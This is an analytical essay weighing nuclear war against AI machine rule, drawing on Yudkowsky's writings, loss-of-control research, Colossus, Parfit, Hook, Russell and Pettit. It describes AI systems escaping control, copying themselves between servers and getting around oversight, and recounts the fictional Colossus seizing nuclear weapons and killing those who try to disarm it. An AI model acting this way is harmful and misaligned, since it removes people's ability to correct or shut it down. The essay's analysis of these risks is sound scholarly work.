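# Nuclear catastrophe or machine rule: which would be worse, and which would people choose?

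## What is being compared, and where the claim comes from

In a nuclear catastrophe, states fight a large nuclear war that, together with its aftermath, kills hundreds of millions to billions of people, though not necessarily everyone. Any survivors still control what is left. Under machine rule, artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold decisive control over human affairs and humans cannot overrule them, though the cities may stand and most people may live. Some people claim that humans would choose nuclear war over machine rule, and some claim that they should.

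Decisive control means the power to settle the outcomes that matter most against any opposition. A machine can have it without running everything. An AI system that let people keep their jobs, marriages and town councils would still rule if it alone decided who held weapons and whether anyone could switch it off. A system that kept everyone fed, healthy and at peace would also count as machine rule if it had this power, and people disagree most sharply about that case.

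### Three readings of the claim

"Humans would choose nuclear war over machine rule" can express a prediction, a judgement or a readiness to act, and people who argue about it often switch between these meanings.

The claim that people would choose nuclear war over machine rule can be read as a prediction or as a judgement. The prediction is about what people would do or say if given the choice. Surveys are relevant to it, and so are the Cold War polls that asked about nuclear war and Communist rule. It could come true even if the choice were foolish. The judgement is that people would be right to choose war, which no poll can settle. Someone might think machine rule is the worse fate and still expect most people to accept it if they stayed comfortable.

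Readiness to act is different again. It means that a government or a movement would risk war now to prevent machine rule. The best-known example is a 2023 article in TIME by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Vice covered under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. "Preferable" was the headline writer's word. In the passage that Vice quotes, Yudkowsky wanted allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large AI training runs. He was also writing about AI that kills everyone rather than AI that governs.

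The word "humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean the individuals a pollster asks, the few leaders who would decide on a nuclear war, or everyone who would live under either outcome, including children and the unborn, whom nobody asks.

### Certain outcomes and gambles

The headline also turned a risk of war into a certainty. Choosing between a war that has happened and machines that have taken over is much starker than choosing between a risk of each, and a person can consistently give opposite answers to the two questions.

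A little arithmetic shows why. Give a free and peaceful future the value 1, a future with a nuclear catastrophe in it the value *n*, and machine rule the value *m*, with *n* and *m* both below 1. If humans stay in control and run a probability *p* of nuclear catastrophe, their prospects are worth on average (1 − *p*) + *pn*. That beats the certainty of machine rule whenever

*p* < (1 − *m*) / (1 − *n*).

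Someone who thinks war is much worse than machine rule might set *n* at 0 and *m* at 0.5. Given a choice between certain war and certain machine rule, this person would choose machine rule, but would still keep humans in charge at any risk of war below 50%. If *m* were 0.95, meaning that machine government is nearly as good as freedom, the tolerable risk would fall to 5%. These numbers are invented, and some people reject this kind of averaging when the stakes are so high. Still, the claim that humans should keep control *at a high risk* of nuclear disaster is far easier to defend than the claim that they should prefer the disaster itself.

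Machine rule is also a gamble, because nobody who hands over control can be sure what kind of ruler will result. In the formula, *m* is therefore an average over good and bad rulers. If a kind ruler is worth 0.9, a murderous one is worth 0, and the two are equally likely, *m* is 0.45 and the tolerable risk of war (with *n* still at 0) rises to 55%.

Most real disputes take this form. In *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, Macias (2023) argued for AI government as a way out of nuclear danger. A commenter, Jackson Wagner, replied by comparing two risks that both build up over the years. Wagner put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 0.5% a year, or roughly 15% over thirty years, and thought AI was probably the greater danger. Wagner would gladly have accepted another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for a pause in which researchers could work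 on making AI safe. At Wagner's rate, the chance of nuclear war in that decade is a little under 5%. Someone could accept that trade and still think nuclear war is about the worst thing that could happen.

### Kinds of machine rule

Researchers usually write about "loss of control" rather than "machine rule". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

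Loss of control is a broader idea than machine rule, since an AI system might escape its operators and copy itself from server to server without governing anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) broadens the idea further by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If faulty software caused a food supply to fail, for example, the disruption alone would count as a loss of control.

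By their definition, survivors of a nuclear war who cannot feed their families have also lost a great deal of control, even though no machine gives them orders. Saying that humans are still in charge after such a war may mean little more than that nobody else is. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A farmer in a nuclear-armed state has never had a say over the missiles, and might keep the farm under a machine government. Anyone who says that humanity would lose its self-rule has to explain how much of it most people have now.

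Machine rule could come about in several ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for a more direct route, in which humans deliberately release highly autonomous systems. The route matters especially for the prediction, because people may never face the choice if they lose control gradually through dependence, a possibility that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also raises.

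How the machines treat people is a separate question from how they came to power. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) distinguish scenarios by whether humans control a very powerful AI and whether it is aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human goals. They rank an AI that is neither controlled nor aligned as the worst case. They concede that people would be "stripped of agency" under an uncontrolled but aligned AI, but rank it second best, ahead of a misaligned one that humans can still correct.

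Druzin and colleagues rightly qualify that ranking with "arguably." Someone who cares about the long run could reasonably reverse it, because a harmful machine that people can correct does damage only until they correct it, while an uncontrolled machine that behaves well could stop doing so at any time. They are chiefly concerned with extinction, so they have little reason to judge how bad losing agency would be, and they do not compare a benign overlord with a nuclear war.

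Their "misaligned" category includes both a hostile ruler and an indifferent machine, which need to be separated here. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an indifferent machine ordered to make paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips or the machinery for making them. Such a machine might wipe out humanity, whereas a hostile one might have reasons to keep people alive.

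The remaining question is whether people could ever undo the arrangement. Even a regime that ignores every vote, order and off switch can still fall to a ruinous revolt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery of control as the critical one. Where recovery is impossible, the result is lock-in, meaning people can no longer change the arrangement of power or values they live under. Combining treatment with reversibility gives six cases.

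| How the machines treat people | People could undo it, at great cost | Nobody can undo it (lock-in) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | People live well and could take back control by tearing out systems they depend on | People live well for as long as the machines go on being kind |
| Indifferent | People live in whatever room the machines' projects leave, and might still win more | The machines push people to the margins for good, or kill them as a side effect |
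| Hostile | Coercion and killing, which a successful revolt would end | Permanent oppression, or extinction by design |

Existing scales of severity do not fit this grid neatly. *Signals in the Noise* summarises a scheme from the research group Apollo Research, in which a "bounded" band covers severe damage that is hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" band covers events that are both maximally severe and permanent. The argument about self-rule depends on the case of a kind ruler whom nobody can ever remove. That case fits neither band, because it is permanent without being severe, at least on any ordinary measure of harm.

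Extinction is the death of every human being, which is more than the collapse of civilisation. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of what humanity could have become. Bostrom's definition, which Druzin and colleagues quote, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might include the machines. If only humanity's future counts, hostile lock-in is an existential catastrophe, but a nuclear war that people eventually recover from is not, however many it kills. Whether kind lock-in is one depends on whether governing themselves is a large part of what humans could have become, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that.

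### Colossus

The claim has no identifiable author. Fear of machine rule is older than the bomb and appears in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), though the machines in that book never take control. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control eventually. The classic version of the comparison with nuclear war is *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander. Joseph Sargent directed the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970.

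In the film, Dr Charles Forbin builds a supercomputer called Colossus to command the American nuclear arsenal, on the theory that an unemotional machine will keep the peace better than people can. The designers seal it inside the Rocky Mountains so that no enemy can tamper with it, but this also prevents them from reaching it themselves. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. The two machines begin with simple multiplication and soon exchange mathematics that no human can follow. When the alarmed American and Soviet leaders cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, and Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

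Forbin and his colleagues then try to disarm the warheads in secret. Colossus, by now merged with Guardian, lets them continue for a while, then detonates two missiles in their silos, killing thousands. In a broadcast to the world, it offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", as quoted in All The Tropes' *Colossus*, and adds, "Obey me and live, or disobey and die." It also argues that its domination is less bad than domination "by others of your species", a line Pynadath (2007) picks out in the tongue-in-cheek column *Evil AI @ The Movies*.

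SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film's subtext as "the usual one": that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender autonomy to machines. The phrase "the usual one" is decent evidence that critics came to see the idea as a commonplace of the genre with no particular inventor. It is weaker evidence of how the idea was seen in 1970, because the entry was written long afterwards. The comparison is also between machine rule and a risk of war, not a certain war.

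The ultimatum poses a different choice, because the machine is the one threatening destruction. People who defy Colossus are hit with its missiles and may well not be free of it afterwards. The choice between human control with a danger of war and machine control without that danger comes at the start of the story, when the President gladly hands over control of the arsenal.

Colossus is also hard to place in the table. It ends war and promises a new golden age, but it kills anyone who interferes. Its rule may not even be permanent. In Jones's sequels, Martians disable Colossus, ending its rule, because they want half of the Earth's oxygen. Taking that much would kill nearly a quarter of humanity, so people are in more danger than they were under Colossus.

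Colossus does not expect people to go on preferring the danger. It tells Forbin that humanity will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" in both the film and the novel, but the novel then ends by repeating the word as a question.

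## The case that nuclear war is the lesser evil because humanity can recover from it

One argument for preferring nuclear catastrophe to machine rule is about repair. People could probably rebuild after a war, and they probably could not take power back from machines that outclass them. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A large nuclear war would probably leave survivors.
2. Given time, survivors could rebuild a technological civilisation under human direction.
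3. People who lose control to machines far more capable than themselves probably cannot regain it.
4. A permanent loss outweighs a temporary one, however large the temporary one is.
5. Nuclear catastrophe is therefore a lesser evil than machine rule.

The claim about survivors is the safest of these, since even estimates that put the dead in the billions imply many survivors. The claim about rebuilding is shakier because no civilisation has ever come through a global nuclear war, so it rests on evidence from smaller disasters. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within about two hundred years. But the plague left barns, tools and the climate as they were. Survivors of a nuclear war would lose much of that. They would also lack the easily reached coal and oil that powered the first industrial societies, though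 they would have libraries and a great deal of scrap metal.

Humanity might be unable to regain control from machines. In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. Another reason to expect machine rule to last is that human tyrannies tend to end when the tyrant dies or the army changes sides, whereas machines that controlled the weapons directly would need neither an heir nor an army.

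*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, disputes the analogy. It argues that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would face the same limits as human planners, because nobody can efficiently predict how markets, societies and ecosystems react to interference. That may be true of steering a whole civilisation, but holding power takes less foresight. Stalin, for example, ruled until his death without being able to predict the Soviet economy.

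A permanent loss is not always worse than a temporary one. The dodo's extinction is permanent, but few people would consider it worse than the Second World War. The argument therefore requires a more specific claim, that machine rule would permanently destroy most of what is valuable in the human future. Whether that is true depends on the machines. The argument also depends on how much weight the future should get relative to the people alive now.

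### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much larger. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction might prevent nearly all of human history.

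Parfit named two groups who could agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would mourn the happy lives that nobody would live. Others, who care little about that sum, would mourn the loss of further progress in science, in the arts and towards a just world.

He was comparing two wars. The recovery argument puts hostile machines in place of the war that kills everyone, and relies on the same thought about the future. A little algebra shows how heavily. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *f* the share of them a war kills, *r* the probability that the survivors recover, and *F* the value of all future generations, measured in present lives. Suppose that recovery saves the whole of that future and failure loses all of it, which is crude but will do. Then:

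- a nuclear war costs *fN* + (1 − *r*)*F*;
- extinction costs *N* + *F*.

If recovery is certain, Parfit's judgement holds even on a modest view of the future. Suppose *N* is the present population and *F* is the value of the future, measured in lives. A war that kills 99% of people loses 0.99*N*, and going on to extinction loses a further 0.01*N* + *F*. The further loss is larger once *F* exceeds 0.98*N*, or about as many lives as there are people today. If the chance of recovery is 60%, the future has to be worth about five times the present population. At 50% or below, the judgement fails however vast the future is, because the war alone loses at least half of the future's expected value. Parfit's comparison therefore depends on recovery being likely and can't be used to show that it is.

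Extinction still costs more than war at any value of *r* and *F*, so a person who is certain that the machines will kill everyone does not need future generations to prefer the war. They matter once there is doubt. Suppose the choice is between a certain war and a probability *q* that machines kill everyone, with a good future otherwise. War costs less when

*fN* + (1 − *r*)*F* < *q*(*N* + *F*).

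For someone who gives future generations no weight, *F* is zero and the condition becomes *q* > *f*. If the war would kill half of humanity, it is the better choice only if the machines are more than 50% likely to kill everyone. For someone who thinks the future matters far more than the present, the terms in *N* are negligible and the condition is close to *q* > 1 − *r*. If recovery is 95% likely, war is the better choice once the machines are more than about 5% likely to kill everyone. These two people's thresholds differ by a factor of ten, even if they agree on all the facts.

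### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky is the writer most often linked with this argument, but his published claims are narrower than people tend to think. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he responded to an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. He had declined to sign it because he thought its proposal didn't go far enough. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth and all other biological life.

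He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he thought other states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. In the sentence that drew the most attention, he accepted "some risk" of nuclear exchange and wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing "AI extinction scenarios" has priority over "preventing a full nuclear exchange".

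Two days later, after some readers had taken him to be calling for nuclear strikes, Yudkowsky clarified that he had meant conventional strikes on a data centre, even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. If there were a nuclear exchange, the other country would have started it. He wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me".

The same clarification goes further than "some risk". Yudkowsky imagined Britain, the United States and China coming to believe that large training runs might annihilate humanity, while Russia went ahead with one. He wrote that those countries would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed, even if Russian nuclear retaliation were certain. He was describing how states with that belief would reason, and he added that they should announce their intentions early even if the belief were false,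 because unclear intentions had helped to start both world wars. But the passage strongly suggests that he would consider an actual nuclear war, and not only the risk of one, less bad than extinction by AI.

Yudkowsky came even closer to the recovery argument on Twitter, when someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across the board). He replied that there should be enough survivors in close contact to form a viable breeding population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply. "So long as that's true," he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." According to LessWrong users who quoted the tweet, he later deleted it because he feared people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. It doesn't propose one, but he set the limit on acceptable deaths at the point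 where recovery would fail, as someone who gave enormous weight to the future would.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still propose that an international coalition should stop rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", as Reason's reviewer quotes them. They accept the risk of nuclear war because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". In an online supplement, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they write that governments would be far less likely to run secret projects if they saw superintelligence as a "global suicide button". Their argument is again about suicide and hardly concerns government by machines. A reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* thought the plan had a huge chance of starting a thermonuclear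 war, "saving AI the job" of killing everyone.

All of these arguments compare nuclear war with AI that kills everyone. The Vice headline instead compared nuclear war with "Developing Advanced AI", which is a technology rather than a disaster. Someone who read only the headline could take that to mean anything from rule by robots to a better chatbot. The article reports that Yudkowsky expects AI to wipe out humanity. It also says that he wants countries to threaten to "nuke" those that continue the research, though he has denied wanting this. It sums up his position as trying to stop "The Terminator from happening", a reference to films in which machines start a nuclear war.

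Yudkowsky has ranked nuclear war as better than extinction, and many people who reject everything else he says about AI would agree. His authority, for those who grant him any, therefore doesn't support the claim that nuclear war is better than machine rule.

### If the machines let people live

Researchers who share Yudkowsky's worries sometimes distinguish defeat by AI from human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with humanity's interests, "which likely results in human extinction". By writing "likely", they allow for some chance that people would survive under machine rule. They list a permanent authoritarian regime as a separate danger.

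An AI takeover might not kill everyone. According to Asterisk's review *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but whether this would mean extinction is more controversial. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers the death toll separately. Killing large numbers of people might help machines seize or keep power. Their industry might also kill people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. Machines that had no need to do either could leave many people alive.

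If people survived under machine rule, the recovery argument would have to show that their life was a loss on the scale of extinction. It probably could if the machines were hostile, since permanent oppression destroys most of what anyone values in the future. Rule by indifferent machines that confined people to a shrinking part of the planet would come close to that scale of loss. The argument is harder to make against kind machines, where its emphasis on future generations starts to weaken it.

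Let *k* be the share of the future's value that survives under kind machine rule. Nobody dies in the takeover, so the loss is (1 − *k*)*F*. If *F* is very large, war loses less only when *k* is smaller than *r*, the chance of recovery. With a 95% chance of recovery, war is the better choice only if kind rule would lose more than 5% of the future's value. With a 70% chance, that threshold rises to 30%.

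Classical utilitarians, one of the two groups who agree with Parfit about extinction, would have no reason to think that kind machine rule sacrifices anything. Happy people would go on being born for a billion years, perhaps in larger numbers than if humans had stayed in charge and kept fighting. A utilitarian who thinks war is far better than extinction should therefore prefer kind machine rule to war. Parfit's other group, who value human progress in science and towards justice, might hesitate. For them, it matters whether people achieve that progress themselves or receive it from machines, and some would say that justice imposed by a ruler nobody can remove is not justice. But that argument is about the value of self-rule and doesn't depend on whether humanity could recover from nuclear war.

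Defenders of the recovery argument still have a reply that does not depend on self-rule. Kind machines may not stay kind, and people who can't remove their rulers can't correct them either. If the machines had a 1% chance per century of turning cruel or careless, the chance that they were still kind after ten thousand years would be about 37%. So *k* should reflect the risk that a good ruler turns bad, since even a small risk adds up over a very long future.

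The reply is a strong one against anyone who assumes that kind rule would last, but it applies to people as well. At the rate of 0.5% a year that Jackson Wagner suggested for nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war in a century is about 39%. If the recovery argument is right, humans could rebuild after each war, but each recovery could also fail. Anyone who prefers human control on these grounds has to think that the accumulated risk of a failed recovery is smaller than the risk of a kind machine changing, and it is not obvious how to estimate the second risk.

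### Billions of living people

The writer at Vice objects on moral grounds that Yudkowsky is willing to kill potentially billions of people to prevent something he fears. Nuclear weapons exist and people have seen what they do, while the murderous superintelligence is hypothetical. More generally, accepting the recovery argument means sacrificing people who are alive for people who may never exist.

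If the alternative is certain extinction, the case for preferring nuclear war doesn't have to rest on future generations. Many people alive today would die in a nuclear war, but the machines would kill more of them. Yudkowsky's article in TIME says very little about distant generations. It centers on a child named Nina, who has just lost a tooth, and the fear that she won't live to grow up. A parent could accept his reasoning without any view on people born in a thousand years.

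But Nina might also die in the war. If extinction by AI is possible but not certain, the war may kill people who would have lived had nobody acted, and the objection returns. Some of them may live in countries that had no say in the decision, since fallout and famine cross borders. If we count only people alive today, a war that killed half of humanity would be justified only if AI were more likely than not to kill everyone.

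A defender can answer that not all future people are equally remote. If an event set in motion today killed everyone in 2050, its victims would include twenty-year-olds who are not yet born. Almost nobody thinks their deaths would count for nothing because they did not exist when someone made the decision. Counting them adds to the eight billion or so people now alive without requiring any duty to bring extra people into existence, though it still falls well short of counting everyone in Parfit's billion years. Someone who accepts only this much would put the threshold for war near the one for present people alone, because both catastrophes would endanger the people who will be born anyway over the next few decades.

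Another answer is that governments already accept this kind of sacrifice. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to devastate another country, and risks devastation in return, to avoid defeat. If it were struck first, its leaders would save the most lives by not firing back, but they promise to retaliate so that nobody will strike. The defender argues that if this is tolerable to avoid defeat by other humans, it is at least as tolerable to avoid extinction.

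The comparison is flawed because many people accept deterrence expecting the threat to work. They would be horrified to carry it out, and some doubt that doing so could ever be right. Yudkowsky can't easily rely on that distinction, because his 30 March addendum said that threatening force and never having to use it was "not very morally distinct" from using it. He also said that advocates of a treaty should be honest about the harm enforcing it might cause. That honesty makes his position clearer but also more open to criticism, because he has to defend the war itself as well as the threat.

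### Whether recovery only brings the choice back

If survivors rebuild, they will rediscover computers. No physical law keeps silicon minds below biological ones, as Lawfare's reviewer points out in laying out the 2025 book's case, so physics will not stop them from building a superintelligence. Their descendants would then face the decision that the war was supposed to settle.

In the comments under Arturo Macias's LessWrong essay on AI government, a critic objected to his description of nuclear war as an existential problem. The critic used "existential risk" to mean a risk of killing everyone, and by that definition considered nuclear war a very minor danger compared with AI research. Macias replied that a full exchange between NATO and Russia would kill tens of millions of people in the first week, that electromagnetic pulses from the explosions would wreck power systems and most electronics,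 and that nuclear winter would raise the death toll into the billions. He added that more nuclear wars would inevitably follow.

The critic asked why, if war destroys societies, Europe did not collapse in either world war, or China when it suffered a civil war and a Japanese invasion at the same time. The critic also said Macias had not explained how everyone would die. Even if a nuclear war killed 80% of humanity, which the critic thought barely possible, some of the other 20% would surely live on as hunters, gatherers and small farmers. Damage to the grid would not kill everyone either, the critic argued, because people could organise to share food and do other necessary work for the months or years it took to restore the power.

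Macias then conceded that the first large nuclear war would not destroy humanity, "but not a single open society would survive." He pictured impoverished masses, their numbers limited by hunger, ruled by a military aristocracy that kept as much firepower as it could. History would then repeat itself, and in 2,000 years, with luck, people would again be deciding whether to allow artificial general intelligence, so he asked, "What is the point?"

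The critic complained, with some justification, that Macias kept making new claims without defending the old ones. When asked for evidence that societies would collapse and that no open one would survive, Macias replied that billions of deaths and the loss of electricity made this too obvious to need arguing. It does need arguing, because some open societies lie far from any likely target and hardship does not always produce dictatorship. The critic's examples also have limits. Western Europe rebuilt after 1945 with help from an American economy that the war had left intact, and a global nuclear war might leave no country able to give such help.

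Even so, the concession moved the dispute to a better question. The critic had shown that survival was likely, and Macias now asked what kind of life would survive. A technological civilisation run by warlords would count as recovery in the sense used here, because humans would direct it. But anyone who prefers war to machine rule for the sake of freedom would have reason to be disappointed, because most people might have no more say under warlords than under machines.

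Macias's question can also be answered directly. Tiberius ruled Rome two thousand years ago, and few people would say that everything since then was pointless because it ended in a hard choice about AI. If the population stayed at 300 million and people lived forty years on average, about 15 billion people would live during a two-thousand-year delay, well above the number alive today. Most of them might be poor and unfree, as most people in the past have been. Someone who thinks those past lives were worth living has little reason to dismiss future lives like them.

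Delay has less appeal as a solution to the problem of machine rule. Suppose that today's civilisation has a probability *s* of building superintelligence and coming through safely, and that a rebuilt one would have a probability *t*. Leaving aside the lives in between, war improves the long-run odds only if

*rt* > *s*.

If recovery is 90% likely and today's chance of success is 1%, a rebuilt civilisation needs only slightly more than a 1% chance for nuclear war to be the lesser evil. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky sees things roughly this way. If today's chance is 80%, the rebuilt civilisation would need a chance of about 89%, and we would need some reason to expect it to do that much better.

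Survivors might remember why the war had started and treat powerful AI as a taboo. They would also have a long time to think before they could build it. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes one of the key machines for advanced chips, and that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. A country ruined by nuclear war would need far longer.

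Time alone would not make the second attempt safer. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that learning to make superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and Barnett and Scher write that reaching the necessary confidence might require decades of dedicated research. People rebuilding farms and power lines would not be doing that research. Meanwhile, some of today's knowledge of how to build AI would survive in books and on disks, and better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. A rebuilt civilisation could therefore become able to make such a system at an earlier stage of industrial growth than the present one did, with no better idea of how to control it. If Macias is right about who would be in charge, generals would decide whether to build it.

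## The case that self-rule is worth more than survival

The recovery argument would fail if survivors never rebuilt anything, but some people would still choose the war. They think life without self-government is not worth keeping, so they would see machine rule as a defeat even if the machines kept everyone fed and at peace for a billion years. Philosophers argued over this idea in the 1950s, when people feared Soviet rule and the two sides' slogans were "better dead than red" and "better red than dead".

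### Jaspers and the two threats

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers lived under the totalitarian rule of the Nazis, who planned to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945, but the American army took Heidelberg first. In 1956 he gave a radio talk about the atom bomb, which he published as a pamphlet in 1957 and followed with a large book in 1958. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) recounts his belief that humanity had gained the power to annihilate itself and would most likely use it unless people changed.

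He saw totalitarian rule as a second threat of the same order. Time's *Books* (1961), a review of the English edition, quotes his comparison: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living." If he is right, people who surrender to stay alive gain nothing.

But Jaspers's comparison could mean either that life under such a government has no worth, or that it lacks one of the best things a life can have. Hundreds of millions of people lived under Soviet rule, and they fell in love, raised children and did work they cared about. Few seem to have thought they would be better off dead. The milder claim is easier to believe, but it doesn't make losing freedom as bad as losing life.

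Jaspers argued for refusing to surrender while working to make both disasters less likely, and he didn't conclude that people should choose the war. He thought despair came from treating uncertain things as certain. As Time summarises him, one atom bomb need not lead to all the others or kill everyone, and people blackmailed into totalitarian slavery might still find some tortuous way back to freedom. He also rejected unilateral disarmament, citing the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956 to show how Russia would have treated Gandhi. He wanted states to accept limits on their sovereignty and individuals to take responsibility for more than themselves. In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet (2024) places him with Hans Morgenthau and Günther Anders among thinkers who looked for ways to escape the danger of the bomb.

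### Hook and Russell

The American philosopher Sidney Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell debated the point in 1958 in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Hook opened with *Foreign Policy for Survival* on 7 April, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 6733* (2004), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's letters. Russell replied on 26 May, and the magazine followed his piece with Hook's *A Freeman's Choice*. In July, Russell wrote *Freedom to Survive* and Hook answered with *Bertrand Russell Retreats*, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 84936* (2004).

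Russell's practical proposals were fairly modest. According to The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958), he wanted a summit meeting, a settlement over Germany and an end to the production of nuclear weapons, by Britain alone if necessary. But he also wrote that if the only alternatives left were Communist domination and the extinction of the human race, Communist domination would be "the lesser of two evils". The press made his view starker by replacing extinction with nuclear war. Christianity Today, an American magazine that attacked his position, quoted a report that he thought Communist domination preferable to "the prospect of nuclear war".

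Hook made his case most clearly in a later essay for *Partisan Review*. Hook (1962) wrote that the Cold War was about people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to say "no" to tyranny. He admitted that the democracies were full of injustice, but he thought people with enough courage and persistence could remove it as long as they could still give or withhold their consent. He added that if fear of a horrible death justified giving in to the Kremlin, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that the living now found tolerable.

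Russell's main reply was that tyrannies end but extinction is permanent. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) wrote that "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible". He applied this to both camps, because some people on each side said they would rather see the species end than see the other side win. His favourite example was the Mongol empire, where, as he put it in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, only a generation separated the horrible Genghis Khan from the admirable Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have produced plenty of contrary examples. In the end he appealed to hope, which he thought any chance of a better world depended on. He conceded that this was "not a logical argument", but he expected most people to find it convincing.

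In answer to the claim that tyrannies eventually end, Hook doubted that anyone could resist a Communist government that ruled the whole world. Resistance movements under Hitler could rely on countries that were still free or still fighting him. Communist dictatorships set up false undergrounds to catch members of real ones. A government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could also order a region to hand over its rebels or be destroyed, and everyone who had favoured surrender the first time would have the same reason to favour it again.

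Russell's other reply was that a nuclear war could not free other people. Americans liked to quote Patrick Henry, the revolutionary who asked for liberty or death, and Russell approved of Henry because his death might have helped to free other Americans. A nuclear war, Russell argued, might kill everyone, leave a few bands of plunderers, or at best produce strict governments that rationed every necessity. Even the strategist Herman Kahn, who defended nuclear war in some circumstances, expected "disaster socialism" afterwards. Russell's argument also weakens Hook's appeal to the war dead, who died so that other people could live in free countries.

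According to Russell's autobiography, Hook thought a world under Russian rule so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Russell was Hook's opponent, and his summary fits poorly with Hook's 1962 essay, which called the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd". In that essay Hook defended a policy of living with some risk of war. He expected the balance of terror to last until states could agree on disarmament with inspections, and he warned that surrender might not even ensure survival, since the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

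### What would be wrong with a kind ruler

Hook and Russell disagreed about how long a brutal government would last. Neither had to consider a ruler that treated everyone well. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the most influential recent account of what would be wrong with such a ruler.

Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone, although the law would let him whip them for fun. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, these slaves are quite free, which many people find absurd. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces his own view to the Romans, who held that a slave had no freedom, however much latitude the master gave. In an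 interview with Persuasion, he described the Roman idea of freedom as having no boss, and by that standard people ruled by even a kind machine would not be free.

The boss need not be human, but it must have something like a will. Winter has no will, so it restricts what people can do without dominating them. Pettit has argued elsewhere, with Christian List, that companies and states can be agents. An AI system that makes plans and acts on them is at least as good a candidate, whether or not it is conscious. A system that applied fixed rules forever would be a harder case, because living under it might be more like living in a harsh climate than having a boss.

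Suppose also that engineers could make a machine whose kindness was certain never to change. Theorists in Pettit's tradition say that free people must be safe from arbitrary interference in their actual situation and in a range of others that could easily have arisen. This machine's subjects would meet that condition. So either they are free, or freedom also requires that people have some control over whatever keeps them safe. I think the second view is closer to what most defenders of self-rule care about.

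None of this shows that death is better than domination. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so any amount takes away some freedom, and people can weigh that loss against others. Calling a slave unfree implies that the slave has a right to freedom and good reason to resist, but not that the slave would be better off dead. Few people who admire slave revolts would admire an outsider who burned down the plantation with the slaves inside. The ideal of freedom from domination is also disputed for ordinary governments. Pettit notes that in 2023 Niko Kolodny challenged its role in arguments about what the state should do.

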